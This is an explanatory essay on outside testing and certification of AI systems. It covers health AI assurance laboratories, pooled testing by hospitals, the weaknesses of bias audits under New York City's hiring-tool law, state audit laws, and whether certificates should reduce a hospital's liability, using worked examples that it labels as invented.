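Shah, Halamka and colleagues proposed shared testing of medical AI in *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (2024). Laboratories with access to patient records would test models for many hospitals, which could then compare products without each needing its own data scientists. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include hospital systems and technology companies, took up the idea and published draft rules for certifying such laboratories in October 2024.

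The main objection is that some of the hospital systems and companies in the coalition also develop AI, so they could help set the rules for their competitors or even test those competitors' products. Republican members of Congress raised similar concerns with the FDA in 2024. CHAI's draft rules required laboratories to disclose conflicts of interest with the developers whose models they test. Disclosure lets a hospital discount a suspicious result, but it leaves the conflict in place. A stronger rule would bar a laboratory from testing any product that competes with its owner's products.

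The other objection to mandatory testing is its cost. In an invented example, a laboratory charges $50,000 to test each version, and a provider releases three versions a year. The annual bill of $150,000 comes to $300 per customer for a provider with 500 hospital customers, but $15,000 per customer for a start-up with ten. Mandatory testing could therefore protect large providers from new competitors, even if the laboratories were impartial.

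A laboratory's records may also come mostly from large teaching hospitals, which have the data and staff to take part. The results would then be a good measure of baseline accuracy but a poorer guide to how a system would perform at a small rural hospital. The 2024 paper is a proposal, so it contains no evidence of how much local testing the laboratories would replace.

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, began working with CHAI in June 2025, and the two published voluntary guidance that September. It covers how health care organisations govern AI, protect data, inform patients, assess risk and bias, monitor performance, report safety problems and train staff. The Joint Commission and CHAI also planned a voluntary certification based on the guidance.

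Such a certification would assess the buyer instead of the product. An outside assessor could ask a hospital for the results of its local test, which would make it harder for a project manager to skip the test to avoid a delay. But like an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the certification would cover procedures, and a hospital with good procedures could still use a poor alert.

The paperwork could be heavy for small hospitals. Richwine and colleagues found that hospitals with AI use it for an average of nine purposes. If each use took 40 hours to assess and document (an invented figure), the work would occupy one person full-time for nine weeks. A hospital could reduce this by fully assessing only the uses that affect patients' safety and doing a shorter assessment for tools such as scheduling software.

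### Pooled testing by groups of buyers

Small hospitals can also test a product together. They agree on a definition of deterioration, run the same analysis on their own records and combine the counts, so patient files don't need to leave any hospital. If ten hospitals each have 35 patients who deteriorate in a year, a fifth of them over 80, and the alert catches about 80% of cases in every group, the combined counts would be about 280 of 350 cases caught overall and 56 of 70 among patients over 80.

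| | One hospital | Ten hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 35 | 350 |
| Margin of error | ±13 points | ±4 points |
| Those over 80 | 7 | 70 |
| Margin of error for them | ±30 points | ±9 points |

The group learns much more about older patients than any member could alone. However, the narrower margins apply to the average across these ten hospitals. If the alert's true sensitivity varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of seven points, one member could easily be ten points below the average. The group should report each hospital's count beside the total, so an unusual hospital can see that it needs to investigate.

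The study by Edelson and colleagues is close to a pooled test, although all seven campuses belonged to one health system. The researchers applied the same analysis at every campus, so they could identify the one where Epic's score performed worst. Separate hospitals would find this comparison harder because they may record transfers and deaths differently or use different versions of the alert.

If the ten hospitals shared an analyst who costs $100,000 a year (an invented figure), each would pay $10,000. Some hospitals may prefer to let others pay and then read the results. The group could limit this by publishing any serious faults but reserving help with local settings for its members. It would also need the provider's permission if the licence restricts sharing test results, though the provider would find it harder to refuse ten customers asking together than one.

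### New York City's hiring-tool law

Pooled evidence is less useful when buyers cannot tell how much of it they supplied. This has happened under New York City's Local Law 144, which covers some hiring and promotion software. Since July 2023, employers that use such software have had to obtain an independent bias audit of it every year, post a summary online and notify candidates. A New York hospital that uses software to rank job applicants could fall under this law.

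The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by dividing the share of that group the tool selects by the share it selects of the most-selected group. If the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. Federal regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, though this is a rule of thumb. The city's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the tool without breaking this law.

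Few employers have posted audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their software falls under it. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool counts only if the employer does one of the following:

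- relies on its output alone
- gives its output more weight than any other criterion
- uses its output to overrule a human judgement.

An employer that weights the software's score and an interview equally can conclude that it needs no audit. Outsiders cannot easily check this, which is why the study's title refers to "null compliance" instead of non-compliance.

The audits that employers do post can be hard to interpret. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, analysed 116 audits from 44 reports, all they could find up to November 2024. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so the audit on an employer's website may contain little or none of that employer's data. Reports on the hiring tool HireVue posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to share some of the same underlying analyses. Employers can set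 different cut-off scores, so the same software can select different shares of each group at different companies.

When there was too little real data, auditors could use test data, and 16% of the reports did. In some of these audits, the applicants' scores were random numbers. Such an audit can show that the auditor's formula works, but not how the hiring tool treats people.

Missing information was a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a tool selected *s* of the *a* applicants known to belong to a group, and *x* applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere from

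s / (a + x) to (s + x) / (a + x)

Suppose the earlier example had another 50 applicants whose sex was unknown. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, it would have selected 40 of 150 women, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.53. If it selected all 50, the ratio would rise to 1.2. Among audits that disclosed how many applicants were unknown, 70% of impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. The worst case is unlikely because it puts all the unknown applicants in one group. If they had the same demographic mix as the known applicants, the share would fall to 28%.

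The city has also done little to enforce the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of enforcement up to June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department relied on complaints, but 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) adds that the department seldom used the technical help available from another city office.

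The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. It has since gained a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a research division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities. Stronger enforcement could reveal employers that wrongly decided they were exempt, but it would not make a pooled audit more informative, because the law allows pooling.

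In September, Gioino (2026), in *New York City writes bill to rein in AI*, reported on proposed bills that would require an outside body to validate an AI system before a company could sell it in the city. Council Speaker Julie Menin argued that regulation would increase people's trust in the technology. The council scheduled a hearing for 5 October.

The US Chamber of Commerce objected that the validation bill could function as an approval system and delay widely used, low-risk products. In the written testimony *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, Tomkowitz (2026) also complained that several of the bills would require businesses to meet standards that do not exist yet. The Chamber would limit the duty to clearly defined high-risk uses and replace approval with assessment and documentation. Limiting the duty makes sense, because a spelling checker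 does not need the same scrutiny as a tool that rejects applicants. But relying on documentation would have the same weakness as internal control in the EU.

### Who has to assess AI under other laws

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first US state law to require large developers of the most advanced AI models to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028. The audits could help a hospital judge the company whose model runs its chatbot, but the hospital would still have to check the chatbot's clinical notes.

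Few governments impose duties of this kind. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) surveys rules for general-purpose AI in the EU and 19 other jurisdictions, none of which has a company at the frontier of AI development. It identifies 136 provisions on evaluation and verification, only six of them in binding law. Self-assessment appears in 90 of the provisions, and 30 allow an independent third party to do the assessment; some offer a choice and are counted in both groups.

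These counts measure how often governments write about each kind of assessment, not how many systems each kind covers. One binding EU article can affect more companies than a dozen voluntary guidelines. Of the 25 Australian provisions, 13 come from the state of New South Wales.

The survey also found that requirements for outside assessment often come from older rules on finance and data protection. In the United Arab Emirates, for example, central bank guidance calls for qualified outside parties to review the cybersecurity of financial institutions' AI suppliers every year. Japan uses the government's power as a buyer through a procurement guideline that requires a check before a generative AI system goes into use and another after a major model update. The second check keeps the result more current than a single certificate would.

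Most of the rules specify a type of test but not the result needed to pass. A certifier and a buyer could divide the work perfectly under such a rule and still disagree about whether the system is acceptable.

### Whether a certificate should reduce liability

If a certified alert misses a patient who then dies, the family may sue the hospital. One view is that the certificate should reduce what the hospital owes, because the hospital could not inspect the training data or search the code for errors. Making it pay for a fault that a competent certifier also missed would punish it for something it couldn't have prevented. Lower liability would also give hospitals a reason to demand certificates, and might persuade small hospitals to adopt a useful product they would otherwise consider too risky.

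The opposing argument is that the hospital would have less reason to do its own part of the work. In an earlier example, a $30,000 local test had a 20% chance of revealing a fault that would cost the hospital $400,000, so the test saved $80,000 on average. If the whole $400,000 is compensation to patients and a certificate reduces the hospital's liability by 70%, the average saving falls to $24,000, which is less than the test costs. In this example, any reduction above 62.5% (1 − 30,000 / 80,000) makes the test cost the hospital more than it saves, although the test is just as valuable to patients as before.

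Reduced liability also shifts part of the loss to injured patients unless someone else compensates them. They could sue the provider or the certifier, but the years of conflicting judgments over PIP implants suggest that this can be difficult.

US law already gives some device manufacturers more protection from lawsuits when the FDA has reviewed their products more closely. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that premarket approval shields manufacturers from many claims under state law. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had largely refused the same protection for a device cleared through the less thorough 510(k) process. The rulings concern manufacturers, but the same principle could apply to buyers such as hospitals. A certificate based on a thorough product test would then reduce the buyer's liability more than one based on the provider's documents.

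Connecticut has chosen a compromise for employment decisions. Under its law SB5, an employer cannot defend itself against a discrimination claim by saying that it used an automated tool. But courts and the state's human rights commission may consider evidence that the employer tested for bias, Cunningham and Witt explain. Such evidence can help the employer but does not guarantee that it will win. The law's framework for these tools takes effect in October 2027.

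A similar rule for hospitals could follow the split between common and site-specific properties. A hospital that used the certified version within its stated settings and did local checks would owe less if the harm came from a hidden error in the model. It would remain fully liable if its laboratory feed sent results in the wrong units. Some cases would be hard to classify, such as when the alert was weak for patients over 80 and the hospital had also set the threshold too high. The hospital's test records would then help a court separate the two causes, which would give cautious managers a reason to keep those records instead of avoiding them.
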